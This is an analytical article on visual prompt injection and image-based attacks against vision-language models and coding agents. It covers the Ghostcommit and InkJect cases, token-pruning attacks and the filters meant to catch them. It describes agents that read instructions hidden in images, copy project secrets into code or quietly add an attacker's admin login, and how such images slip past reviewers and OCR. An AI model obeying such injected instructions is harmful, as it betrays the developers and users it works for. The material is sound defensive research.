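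The argument also extends to other kinds of hidden text. If the model received only the appearance of a page, a person could see exactly what the model was given by looking at the page, a simple check that text input doesn't allow.

How well this works depends on what the software draws. A browser leaves out hidden passages, but a compression tool draws the characters it receives, so the hidden passages appear in ordinary type if an agent has downloaded the page's source.

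| Trick | What happens when software draws the source text |
|---|---|
| Invisible Unicode characters | They disappear, or turn into empty boxes |
| Lookalike letters | The difference disappears |
| Odd or broken byte sequences | They no longer reach the model, but the drawing software has to handle them |
| HTML comments, white text, text of zero size | They become readable for the model and for anyone who opens the image |
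| An instruction in plain view | Nothing changes |

The difference between lookalike letters is sometimes useful. An agent deciding whether an email comes from a real bank or an impostor could find a Cyrillic letter in the address by checking its characters, but in a picture the real and fake addresses look the same.

Rendering text as an image also limits attackers in a way that screenshots do not. An attacker who can only supply characters to a compression tool cannot control individual colour values, which the adversarial images of 2023 required. Karpathy's proposal, however, would also let models accept arbitrary pictures.

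The last row of the table is the main problem for his argument. Removing the tokenizer changes how words reach the model without teaching it whose words to follow. Brave's attack on Fellou used a visible instruction and would work just as well without a tokenizer.

### Refusing a harmful request that is hard to read

Song, Han and colleagues found in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) that models refuse harmful requests less often when rendered text is harder to read. They suspect that deciphering the text interferes with judging it, and they propose a defence that separates the two.

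A fixed prompt tells the model to transcribe the text in the image exactly, then to assess whether the transcript is harmful, and only then to answer or refuse. Song and colleagues write the process as a product of three probabilities:

P(R, S, T | I) = P(T | I) · P(S | T) · P(R | S, T)

I is the image, T the transcript, S the safety judgement and R the response. The middle term does not contain I, so the judgement depends only on the transcript. The idea is that models' most effective safety training has been on text.

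In practice, one model writes all three parts in a single answer while the image is still in its context, so the image can still affect how it judges the transcript. A stricter version would pass the transcript to a second model that never receives the image.

Even the simple version reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL from about 67% to 4%. To find out whether the prompt made models overcautious, Song and colleagues also tried it on 300 harmless questions about documents. None of the three models refused any of the questions, and all three gave better answers with the prompt than without it. GPT-4.1's score for matching the correct answer rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

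The defence roughly doubles the length of the model's output. That may be acceptable for a single photograph of a form, but with optical context compression the cost is much higher, because the model has to write out every page. For a full pxpipe page, using the project's own estimates of 3.7 characters per text token and an output price of five times the input price, the calculation is:

```text
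Page as an image:             1,456 input tokens
Same page as text:            28,392 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 7,670 input tokens
Page written out by the model: 7,670 × 5 ≈ 38,400 input tokens in price
```

Transcribing the page would cost about five times as much as sending the original text. A user of such a tool would do better to check the text before turning it into an image, which also avoids the risk that the model misreads a word and judges the text on that error.

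### Cisco's test of 1,000 requests

In the Cisco experiment, by contrast, hard-to-read text made all four models comply less. The full paper, *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), gives results for twelve type sizes. The table shows the share of the 1,000 requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Plain text | Image, standard type size | Image, highest of twelve sizes | Image, smallest size |
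|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 16.4% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 73.8% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

Once the text was legible, its size made little difference. The paper also lists a second set of results for the standard size, with 18.0% for Claude and 43.4% for Qwen3-VL, so differences of a few points mean little. Heavy blur lowered every model's rate, and Claude's fell to 0.7%. Rotating the text cut Claude's rate by about half, although the paper describes Claude as relatively stable under rotation.

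The mix of requests explains part of the gap in compliance between text and images. Almost a quarter of the requests used GCG, a method that adds a calculated string of mostly meaningless tokens to a request. GPT-4o complied with 76.4% of these as text and 4.9% as images, and they account for nearly 60% of its overall gap. GPT-4o rarely complied with handwritten jailbreaks, the largest group, in either form (10.1% as text and 2.2% as images).

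This is some evidence for Karpathy's view, since a string optimised as a sequence of tokens may lose its effect when it is rendered as an image. Claude's compliance rate on the same requests fell from 59.4% as text to 11.4% as images. But Qwen3-VL's rate barely changed, from 71.6% to 72.9%, so the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, with opposite results. It complied more often with text than with images in Cisco's test, but more often with hard-to-read images than with text in Song and colleagues' test. When the requests were plain text, Claude complied with nearly half of Cisco's and none of Song and colleagues', so the requests and scoring must differ a great deal.

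Cisco's researchers switched off the cloud provider's guardrails for the three commercial models. They had GPT-4o judge the answers and counted an answer as a success if it gave any useful information, even with warnings. Song and colleagues used three other models as judges and had a person decide when the judges disagreed. Neither team ran the other's requests or images, so the results don't establish whether pictures make models more or less cautious in general. They do suggest that developers should test the model they plan to use with images of the quality it will receive.

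### Distance as a warning signal

Cisco's team also looked for a cheap way to estimate whether a model will read an image as the text it contains. They used embedding models, which, like CLIP, give a picture and a matching text similar vectors. They scaled both vectors to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

d = ‖ image vector − text vector ‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the vectors. The distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. With the JinaCLIP embedding model, the average distance between an image and its own text fell from 1.265 at the smallest type size to 1.090 at the largest. Compliance tended to rise as the distance fell. The correlation across the twelve sizes ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target.

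These correlations compare the averages for each font size, and the smallest sizes, which the models could hardly read, strongly influence them. Compliance had largely levelled off by the third-smallest size, but more than half of the fall in JinaCLIP's distance came at larger sizes. The signal therefore seems to measure mainly whether a model can read the text.

A model can read a request in an image without complying with it. Images of requests from an automated method called GPTFuzz had the smallest average distance from their text, 1.07, and GPT-4o complied with none of them. It complied with 38.4% of those from another method, TAP, whose average distance was 1.12. A harmless, clearly printed invoice would presumably also be close to its own text, so a small distance alone would not identify an attack.

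To calculate the distance, a defender needs a text to compare with the image, but does not know the attacker's text in advance. In their summary, Balakrishnan and colleagues note that images close to known prompt injections are riskier, and they suggest using the distance as a first sorting step. But their experiment compared each image with its exact source text, and did not measure how many new injections such a check would catch or how many harmless images it would flag. A pxpipe page would probably be even harder to check, because one vector would have to represent about 28,000 characters, and the planted sentence might be only a hundred of them.

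### A user's request and a stranger's instruction

In both refusal studies, the harmful request came from the user, and Cisco's researchers also added a text message asking the model to follow the instructions in the image. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec (2025), this is a conflict between serving users and preventing harm, and the model should obey users and developers unless the request falls into certain categories.

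A prompt injection raises a different question, because the person who wrote the instruction has no right to give one.

| Who asks | For something harmless | For something harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Do it | Refuse |
| A stranger, through a downloaded page | Do not act on it | Do not act on it |

The two studies cover only the upper right cell. A model that refuses every harmful request in a picture could still obey every ordinary request from a stranger.

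Many damaging injections are instructions to do something ordinary. Emailing a project file to a certain address is a normal task if the user requested it, but theft if the instruction came from a forum post. A safety check on the transcript would find the same harmless sentence in both cases. To respond correctly, the model has to identify where the sentence came from, which may no longer be clear on a history page.

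## Failures that appear only after image tokens are dropped, 2026

Image-token pruning drops or merges some of a picture's tokens after the model has encoded it, so that processing the picture takes less compute. Optical context compression happens earlier, before the model receives any input. A system could use both, in which case its pages of rendered text would also lose some of their tokens.

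Three papers from 2026 describe images that a model interprets correctly when it processes all the image tokens but misinterprets when some are pruned.

### How software chooses which tokens to drop

Image tokens make up around 80% of a model's input in common tasks that combine pictures and text, according to *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A model can often manage with far fewer, because neighbouring patches often look alike and a question usually concerns a small part of the picture.

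A typical pruning method gives every image token a score and keeps a fixed share of them:

```text
s(j) = average of a(i, j) over the chosen text tokens i
keep the ⌈r × n⌉ image tokens with the highest s(j)
```

Here a(i, j) is the attention from text token i to image token j, n is the number of image tokens, and r is the share to keep. If r is 20%, LLaVA-1.5 keeps 116 of its 576 image tokens. FastV, a widely studied method, prunes this way after the second layer of the language model. VisionZip prunes earlier, using attention inside the image encoder, so the tokens it keeps do not depend on the user's question. It also merges the leftover tokens into a few summary tokens instead of discarding them.

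Suppose an assistant has to say whether a scanned invoice has been paid. The image has eight tokens, and the software keeps four.

| Part of the invoice | Score in the original | Score after a small change to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Logo | 0.22, kept | 0.22, kept |
| Table heading | 0.18, kept | 0.18, kept |
| Signature | 0.15, kept | 0.15, kept |
| "PAID" stamp | 0.13, kept | 0.12, **dropped** |
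| Decorative border | 0.12, dropped | 0.13, **kept** |
| Address | 0.09, dropped | 0.09, dropped |
| Footer | 0.06, dropped | 0.06, dropped |
| Blank space | 0.05, dropped | 0.05, dropped |

The stamp's score falls by only a hundredth. When the model keeps all eight tokens, it gives the stamp almost the same weight as before and probably answers correctly. But pruning removes the stamp, and later layers cannot recover it.

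### Pushing the evidence below the cut

Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the pop-up study) first added random noise to the images. The noise lowered accuracy more in models that pruned tokens than in full models, and the loss grew as the models kept fewer tokens. When the researchers pruned the noisy images using the token ranking from the clean ones, accuracy recovered almost completely. Most of the damage therefore came from changes in the ranking rather than in the tokens' content.

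The Compression-Aware Attack, published in January 2026, deliberately changes how the model ranks image tokens. It alters only the lowest-ranked parts of the picture, raising their scores until they displace the parts that matter. The important parts are unchanged, so the model can still use them when no tokens are dropped. The table gives accuracy when FastV keeps 20% of the tokens and no colour value changes by more than 32 out of 255.

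| Model and test | Original, all tokens | Original, pruned | Altered, all tokens | Altered, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, presence of objects | 97.8% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, presence of objects | 95.5% | 82.0% | 87.5% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA, reading text | 88.2% | 74.3% | 73.5% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reading text | 91.4% | 66.6% | 85.9% | 19.2% |

The object test consists of yes-or-no questions, so 6.1% is far worse than guessing. Across the main experiments, full models lost about 8% of their original accuracy on average, while pruned models lost about 57%. The attack sometimes reduces the full model's accuracy substantially too. LLaVA's text-reading score fell by almost 15 points even with all its tokens.

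This version requires the model's weights and the details of the pruning method. When the team tested pictures calculated on LLaVA against Qwen2.5-VL, they reduced its accuracy by 53% in one pruned configuration and by 14% without pruning. The pictures transferred surprisingly well compared with those of Bailey and colleagues, but Bailey's had to make the model produce particular words, whereas these only have to make useless tokens rank above useful ones.

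The transferable pictures also need a border covering about 30% of the patches, with no limit on how much its colours change. Zhang and colleagues compare it to a natural margin but report no test of whether people would find it suspicious.

### A paired test for the effect of pruning

A wrong answer from a pruned model can have several causes. The model may have been unable to answer even with the original picture, or the attack may have broken the full model as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, propose a test that separates these cases. They ask the same question four times and count a compression-specific failure only if the answers follow this pattern:

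| | All tokens | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | Right | Right |
| Altered picture | Right | Wrong |

The failure rate is the number of questions that the model gets wrong on the altered picture only after pruning, divided by the number it gets right on the original picture both with all tokens and after pruning. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right both ways on the original pictures. On the altered pictures, it gets 50 of those 700 wrong with all tokens and another 140 wrong only after pruning. The failure rate is 140 / 700 = 20%, and the 50 count as ordinary attack successes.

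The team's own attack, CIRA, needs access only to the image encoder, not to the language model's weights, the user's question or the pruning settings. LLaVA-1.5 uses a published CLIP encoder, so an attacker would already have that access. CIRA is designed to reverse the ranking of the tokens while keeping the vectors of the displaced tokens close to their original values, so that the full model can still use them.

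Li and colleagues tested their attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks and four pruning methods that left 32 to 192 image tokens. The attack changed colour values by at most 4. Two earlier attacks, VEAttack and CAGE, also work through the image encoder.

| Attack | Failures with all tokens | Failures only after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| CIRA | 6.9% | 20.4% |
| VEAttack | 46.0% | 5.5% |
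| CAGE | 50.2% | 5.9% |
| Compression-Aware Attack | 3.3% | 3.2% |

The Compression-Aware Attack does much worse here than in its own paper, but that paper allowed changes eight times as large and measured the damage differently. CIRA's rate rose from 12.0% with 192 image tokens to 28.8% with 32.

To test whether the choice of tokens causes these failures, the researchers used images attacked with VEAttack that the model got wrong only after pruning. They swapped 7.5% of the individually kept tokens for dropped ones, without changing the image or the number of tokens. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the answers, while swaps chosen with knowledge of the right answer corrected 42.0%, so in many cases the dropped tokens still contained the evidence.

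CIRA's highest rates on newer models call for some caution. On a text-reading benchmark, it caused compression-specific failures in about 50% of eligible cases on Qwen3-VL-8B with VisionZip. But pruning alone cut the model's accuracy on the original images from 88.6% to 40.6%. A developer who needed a screenshot agent to read menus would presumably reject that configuration for its low accuracy, regardless of the attack.

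The paired test also leaves out pictures that fool the full model but not the pruned one, and these exist. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, pruning often weakened conventional attacks, and Li and colleagues cite other work in which pruning made models more robust. A high rate of compression-specific failures therefore does not prove that pruning makes a model less safe overall.

Li and colleagues tried a defence that ranks the tokens in four slightly shifted copies of the picture and keeps those with the best average rank. Genuine evidence tends to rank near the top in every copy, while most of the attacker's substitutes rank high in only one. With VisionZip, the defence reduced CIRA's failure rate from 18.2% to 3.4% and barely affected accuracy on unaltered pictures. An adaptive attack that took all four copies into account raised the rate to 12.7%. The image encoder also has to process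 four pictures instead of one, which uses some of the computation that pruning was supposed to save.

### Smaller changes, and how much of the effect is the attack

*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also from September, limits changes to 2 out of 255. Changes that small were nearly useless in Bailey and colleagues' attacks, but here they are evidently large enough to cause some wrong answers.

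The attack reduces the image encoder's attention to the 64 most prominent tokens while barely changing the direction of their vectors. Yan and colleagues measure failure in much the same way as the paired test. For LLaVA, they apply this measure at the smallest number of tokens that preserves at least 80% of the model's original accuracy, which excludes the least useful configurations.

| Model | Accuracy kept with all tokens | Failures only after pruning | What the attack used |
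|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 96.3% | 22.1% | Image encoder |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.3% | 46.4% | Whole model and the correct answers |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.9% | 40.4% | Internal image features and models of the pruning methods |

The rows are not directly comparable. For the two newer models, the researchers fixed the share of tokens in advance, and pruning alone reduced both models' accuracy by more than a quarter. The Qwen3.5 attack also relied on much more information than a stranger posting a picture would have.

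The LLaVA figure of 22.1% seems to overstate the attacker's contribution. When the researchers removed the objective that suppresses attention and kept only the one that preserves the vectors, 14.5% of eligible cases still failed after pruning. This reduced version starts from random noise and is not designed to change the ranking. Many of the failures may therefore occur because pruned models are unstable under almost any small change, with the attention objective adding about eight percentage points.

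The LLaVA experiments also differ from normal deployment in two ways. Yan and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly with the picture and incorrectly with a black image, so every question depended on visual evidence. After pruning, they refilled all 576 positions with copies of the remaining tokens, which gave the language model as many tokens as before and removed much of the reason for pruning.

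### Screening with all tokens and deploying with fewer

A company might check uploaded pictures with a full model and then pass them to a cheaper version of the same model that drops some image tokens. The full model can answer correctly about an altered invoice while the cheaper version, which the product uses, gets it wrong. If someone later investigates the mistake with the full model, they will get the correct answer, and the fault will seem to have disappeared.

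Zhang and colleagues point out that some systems adjust the share of image tokens they keep to the available computing capacity. In the same product, a picture could then pass a test under light load and fail it under heavy load. A useful test has to cover the pruning methods and token budgets that the product uses, including its lowest budget.

Comparing the full and pruned answers for every picture would reveal many such failures, but it would require running the full model each time and would produce false alarms. In Li and colleagues' experiments, LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary pictures containing text fell from 60.3% to 49.5% when VisionZip kept 64 image tokens, so at least a tenth of the answers must have changed without any attack. The comparison makes more sense for a sample of pictures, or before an agent does something expensive or irreversible.

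Tampering detectors have had limited success. Yan and colleagues tested three of them on four attacks, with each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless pictures. The table shows the share of altered pictures each detector caught.

| Attack | Feature Squeezing | Mahalanobis-Max | ML-ATD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-Aware Token Attack | 2.4% | 13.4% | 49.7% |
| Compression-Aware Attack | 2.7% | 46.8% | 53.3% |
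| CAGE | 14.7% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Attention suppression alone | 6.4% | 27.8% | 80.1% |

Feature Squeezing makes simple changes to a picture and measures how much the quality of the model's answer changes. In this test the model kept all image tokens, a setting in which the new attack does little harm, and Feature Squeezing caught fewer altered pictures than flagging 5% at random would have. It also measured quality against the correct answers, which a filter in a real product would not have.

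Mahalanobis-Max measures how far a picture's vectors lie from those of normal pictures. Its poor result is consistent with the new attack's design, which is meant to preserve the vectors' directions. ML-ATD, the researchers' own detector, tracks activity through the image encoder, the projection network and the language model. It was trained on examples of attention suppression alone, a closely related attack, but still missed half of the altered pictures.

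Even that result would be hard to use in a busy service. If one picture in 10,000 were altered, a million uploads would contain 100 altered pictures. ML-ATD would catch about 50 of them and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

In all three papers, the model answers questions about single pictures, and an attack succeeds when the answer is wrong. The attacker doesn't try to make the model write a particular sentence or call a particular tool, so these results don't measure how often visual prompt injection succeeds.

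A wrong answer can still cause harm if an agent acts on it, for example by paying an invoice twice because the tokens showing the "PAID" stamp were dropped. To cause this, an attacker would have to make the model overlook a particular detail at the right moment, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error. The experiments also leave out the repeated screenshots an agent takes as it works, which might give the agent a chance to notice its mistake or the attacker another chance to mislead it.

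Users also often cannot tell which commercial systems prune image tokens, and providers have no obligation to disclose it. Zhang and colleagues describe such compression as widely deployed, but they support this mainly with two release announcements for DeepSeek-V3.2. All three sets of experiments used only open models, to which the researchers had added the pruning methods themselves.

Pruning could also matter for written instructions, although none of the three papers tests this. If the screening model prunes and the agent does not, the screening model might drop the tokens that contain an attacker's sentence and approve an image whose text the agent then reads in full. A company can avoid this gap by giving the screening model every image token that the agent receives.

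## Text-only checks in front of agents that read images, 2026

In July 2026 Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga, of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, disclosed Ghostcommit, an attack on coding agents. They put instructions in a picture and added it to a software project. Two automated code reviewers let the picture through without opening it. A coding agent later opened it, followed the instructions and copied the project's passwords into new code.

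### How Ghostcommit works

People propose changes to a shared software project by sending a pull request, which others review before someone merges it into the main version. Many projects now also use automated reviewers based on language models. The two automated reviewers in Ghostcommit were CodeRabbit and Bugbot, which belongs to the code editor Cursor.

Such reviewers work from a diff, a list of the lines that a proposal adds and removes. A picture has no lines of text, so Git, the usual program for tracking changes, prints something like this:

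```text
diff --git a/docs/diagram.png b/docs/diagram.png
new file mode 100644
index 0000000..3f2a9c1
Binary files /dev/null and b/docs/diagram.png differ
```

The reviewer receives the image's name and location but not its contents. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that CodeRabbit's default settings also exclude PNG files from review.

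The attack spreads its work over several steps, none of which looks alarming by itself:

| Step | Why it looks harmless |
|---|---|
| A stranger proposes adding a picture and a file of conventions for coding agents | The file only refers agents to the picture for a technical detail |
| The automated reviewers check the proposal | The text is ordinary, and they do not open the picture |
| Someone merges the proposal | Nothing runs and no data leaves the project |
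| Later, a developer asks a coding agent for an unrelated feature | The request is genuine |
| The agent reads the conventions, opens the picture and copies the secrets into the new code in disguised form | Secret scanners search for strings that look like passwords or keys, and the disguised copy does not |
| The developer publishes the code | It looks like a routine addition |

The attacker then reads the published code and recovers the secrets. These come from a file called .env, where developers commonly keep database addresses and cloud service keys.

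Merging turns an outsider's suggested conventions into the project's own rules, which coding agents are supposed to follow. The picture also gains authority because the rules refer to it. Optical context compression could have a similar effect by drawing a stranger's text on the same page as the user's, but here the project's maintainers raise the text's status themselves.

The attack also works only if the agent loads the conventions file and can open both the picture and the secrets, and if the developer publishes the result without wondering what the odd piece of code is for. Ghostcommit is a proof of concept, and the accounts of it describe no real victims.

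Chattopadhyay and Ediga also examined how carefully projects review pull requests, looking at 6,480 of them from 300 of the most active public projects over 90 days. According to *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, 73% of the merged pull requests had received no substantive review from a person or a program.

Many of the unreviewed changes presumably came from people the project already trusted, so the 73% figure isn't the chance that a stranger's proposal gets through unread. The figure also weakens the case for using a picture, since an attacker doesn't need to hide instructions from a review that never takes place. A picture is useful to the attacker in projects that do review proposals, and it may help in other projects if someone scans the text after the merge.

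### The same theft in plain text

The researchers also tried a pull request that told the agent in plain text to send out the secrets file. Bugbot and CodeRabbit both flagged it as high severity before the merge. When the instructions were in the picture, Bugbot reported no problems.

So both reviewers could recognise the theft when given a description of it. NSFOCUS therefore blames the tools' designers for leaving images out of the review, rather than the models' abilities. In Cursor, for example, the reviewer ignored instructions in a picture that the coding agent then read and followed.

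However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the image. The plain-text version stated its purpose openly in one place, while the other version split the attack between a bland conventions file and an image. A better control would have put the image's half of the attack in another text file and kept everything else the same. The reviewers might have missed some of those attacks too, because each file would have looked less suspicious than the open instruction.

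### One model in three coding tools

The group tested the attack on eleven combinations of coding tool and model. Cyber Security News names ten of them:

| Coding tool | Leaked the secrets | Did not leak them |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2, GPT-5.5 | |
| Antigravity (Google) | Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus, which wrote them into the code and then deleted them |
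| Claude Code (Anthropic) | | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 |

Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity. In Claude Code, it read the same conventions but refused, answering that it would be inappropriate to send out secrets. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) attributes the difference to the harness, the software around a model that determines which files to load, which conventions to trust and which safeguards to apply.

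This is good evidence that the harness matters, since the model was the same. NSFOCUS makes the stronger claim that success depends almost entirely on the tool. But only Sonnet and Opus appear in more than one tool, and all the models listed for Claude Code come from Anthropic, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini would also have refused in Claude Code. The model also made a difference within Antigravity, where Opus behaved differently from the other three.

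Opus's change of mind in Antigravity is only partly reassuring, because it recognised the trick after it had written the secrets into a file. A tool that saved every edit to a shared server would already have leaked them. In Claude Code, Opus never engaged with the conventions. That also kept the secrets safe, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have recognised the attack if the user had told it to follow the conventions.

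The published accounts give an outcome for each combination but not the number of attempts. One run with Sonnet in Cursor succeeded on the first try, which proves that the attack can work. A refusal is weaker evidence, because an attack that succeeds one time in ten would usually fail every time in a handful of attempts.

### A reviewer that opens the pictures

The ASSET group built a prototype reviewer that checks images as well as text. It searches for invisible characters and for suspicious patterns in code, and a language model examines the conventions and any images. The model is a small version of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The whole program runs on one graphics card with 4 GB of memory, so checking images doesn't have to require expensive hardware.

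The group first stress-tested the prototype with fifteen classes of attack. It caught every malicious pull request and raised no false alarms. The group then tested it on 80 pull requests it had not processed before. It caught 49 of the 50 attacks, including every one that used an image, and flagged none of the 30 harmless pull requests.

These results are encouraging for a prototype, but the samples are small. The reviewer caught 49 of 50 attacks, so its true detection rate on similar attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to almost 100%. Its false-alarm rate is even less certain, because a reviewer that wrongly flags 5% of harmless proposals would still flag none of 30 about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%). Across 6,480 pull requests, the number in the group's survey, a 5% rate would produce up to 324 false alarms, and developers tend to switch off tools that interrupt them needlessly.

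The group also tested its tool on kinds of attack it had thought of. An outsider could study the prototype and revise an image until it passed, and the 49 out of 50 result does not measure resistance to such adaptive attacks. Any checker of this type is also a vision-language model itself, so a picture may contain instructions meant for the checker, such as to approve the proposal. A developer can limit the damage by giving the checker no tools and letting it answer only "flag" or "pass", but a wrong "pass" would still let the attack through.

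Reviewing the conventions and the picture together is probably important. A sentence that tells an agent to consult a diagram is normal, and a technical procedure in a diagram can look normal too. The reviewer is more likely to notice the theft if it asks what an agent would do after reading both.

### What it means for a filter to support images

Many developers put a general prompt-injection filter in front of their agent, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Google's Model Armor or Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Prompt Guard is a text classifier, so developers have to extract the words from an image before it can check them. The other three are cloud services whose providers can add new input types at any time, so developers have to check the documentation for the version and filter they use.

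Even when a service clearly states that it accepts images, it may mean quite different checks. Some image filters rate pictures for violence or nudity, and would pass a white page with an instruction in black type. Another service might extract the words with OCR and run its text filter on them. A third might have a vision-language model examine the picture for instructions. Only the last two check for visual prompt injection, and they fail in different situations.

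A PDF can store its text as characters, as a picture of the page, or as both. A filter that reads only the stored characters will find no text on a scanned page, while an agent that receives the rendered page can read all of it. If a PDF contains both characters and a picture, the two may not match.

A developer can settle most of these questions by sending a harmless test instruction first as text and then as an image. If the filter flags only the text, it either isn't receiving the image or isn't checking it for instructions. The test should run through the whole product rather than the filter alone, because the product's code may remove attachments before calling the filter but still pass them to the agent.

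### Adding OCR to a text filter

The easiest way to fix a text-only filter is to run OCR on every image and pass the extracted text to the filter. The developer can keep the existing filter and its rules, and an investigator can later read the extracted text to see what the filter received.

OCR alone would probably have exposed Ghostcommit, because the picture contained rendered text and the reviewers recognised the theft when they were shown it as text. OCR would also help with the banner on a web page whose source contains only an image file, or with a pxpipe page if the software can read the tiny type.

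An attacker who knows about the OCR step can try to write text that the OCR software can't read but the model can. The security company DeepKeep claims to have done this. IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026) reports that distorting the text's perspective was enough to defeat OCR-based scanning, while the models still interpreted the text correctly.

DeepKeep's InkJect attack resembles Ghostcommit. The attacker puts an image in a public code repository, and a user then asks a model to build something using that repository as a reference. In one test, a developer wanted a basic information page for a website, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker, without mentioning it. IT-Online described InkJect nine days before the Ghostcommit disclosure, although NSFOCUS calls Ghostcommit the first practical attack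 to combine instructions in images with an attack through shared code.

According to DeepKeep, the attack worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. The article says that success rates varied but gives no figures, and it does not name the OCR software. DeepKeep sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if readers conclude that existing filters are inadequate. Its claim that models would refuse an attack in text but follow it in an image is also hard to generalise, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with images than with text in Cisco's experiment, although that experiment tested harmful requests from users.

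The claim about distorted text is plausible. Conventional OCR has to find the lines of text before it can recognise the characters in them, so slanted writing can make it fail before recognition begins. A vision-language model has no separate step for finding lines, and it can infer a doubtful word from the rest of the sentence. But in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, PaddleOCR transcribed random letters far more accurately than Qwen2.5-VL. The two kinds of software make different mistakes, and an attacker needs only one image that the model can read and the OCR cannot.

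Small OCR errors can add up and make a filter miss the phrases it searches for. If the software reads each character correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, an exact search for a 20-character phrase will miss it nearly two times in three. A language model used as the filter could tolerate a few wrong letters, but the agent can too, so an attacker can misspell words on purpose.

### Pictures that change after the check

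Even perfect OCR fails if the agent receives a different image from the one the software read. Image scaling can cause this, because the hidden words appear only in the smaller copy.

The opposite mismatch can occur without any trickery if the checker shrinks the picture more than the agent does. A checker that reduces a screenshot from 1920 pixels wide to 336, the input width of LLaVA-1.5, shrinks letters 12 pixels high to about 2 pixels. It cannot read them, but an agent that receives the full-size screenshot can. An agent that can zoom in on part of the screen may also read text that was too small to read in the screenshot the checker approved.

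If the checker downloads an image from a web address and the model's provider later downloads it again, the server can return a different file the second time. An advertisement on a live page can likewise change between the screenshot taken for the check and the one taken for the agent. Older software has the same type of flaw, which security engineers call a gap between time of check and time of use.

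### Instructions without words

NVIDIA researchers have shown that an image can carry an instruction without containing any text. They used pictures like a rebus, a puzzle in which drawings stand for words or parts of words. For example, a drawing of a bee followed by one of a leaf gives "belief". A model that recognises the objects and works out what they mean together may arrive at a command.

OCR returns an empty string for such a picture, which leaves nothing for a text filter to detect. A better OCR program would not help, because the picture contains no text. The same is true of MIRAGE's calculated advertisements.

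A vision-language checker is more likely than a text-only one to catch an instruction drawn as a rebus, because it can recognise the objects, but it must also detect that they form an instruction. If the checker is a much weaker model than the agent, it may approve the image as a harmless row of drawings, while the agent decodes the instruction.

The table shows whether each type of check receives the instruction in a form it could read. A check marked "yes" may still misjudge the instruction.

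| Instruction in the image | Text-only filter | OCR on the original file | Vision-language checker on the original file | Vision-language checker on the agent's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear printed text | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distorted text | No | Unreliable | Usually | Usually |
| Text that appears only after shrinking | No | No | No, unless it shrinks the file in the same way | Yes |
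| Rebus | No | No | If it solves the puzzle | If it solves the puzzle |

### Checking the same pixels

The practical rule is to check the same pixels that the model receives. In code, this means preparing the image once and passing that single result to both the checker and the agent:

```python
pixels = prepare(image_file)      # crop, resize and convert once

if checker.approves(pixels, surrounding_text):
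    agent.send(pixels)            # never the original file again
```

"surrounding_text" is whatever accompanies the picture, such as the conventions file in Ghostcommit. If the product resizes or compresses the picture after the check, the approval no longer applies to what the agent reads.

The provider of a commercial model may do the final resizing on its own computers, where the developer can't inspect the result. The developer can avoid this by shrinking the image below the provider's published limits before the check. Sending the image itself instead of a web address prevents the image from changing between the check's download and the provider's.

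The check also has to cover every route by which a picture reaches the model. Users upload some pictures, but the agent opens others from a project folder, downloads them or captures them from the screen, and a check on the upload form would miss those. Ghostcommit's picture was already in the project when the agent read it. Checking pictures when the agent reads them would have given a second chance to catch it, and would also cover pictures added before anyone installed a reviewer that reads images.

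The preview that Trail of Bits recommended for users follows the same principle. Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* adds that the company wants products to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, particularly when they detect text in an uploaded image. That condition makes sense for photographs, which usually contain no text. Nearly every screenshot contains text, so for a screenshot agent the condition would almost always be met and add little to a general rule of asking before sensitive actions.

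The checker and the agent can read the same image differently, because they may use different image encoders or one may prune image tokens while the other keeps them all. A detector that works directly on the image, without transcribing it, avoids some of OCR's failures but still has this problem. The checker also needs the user's request as context, because many injections ask for something ordinary.

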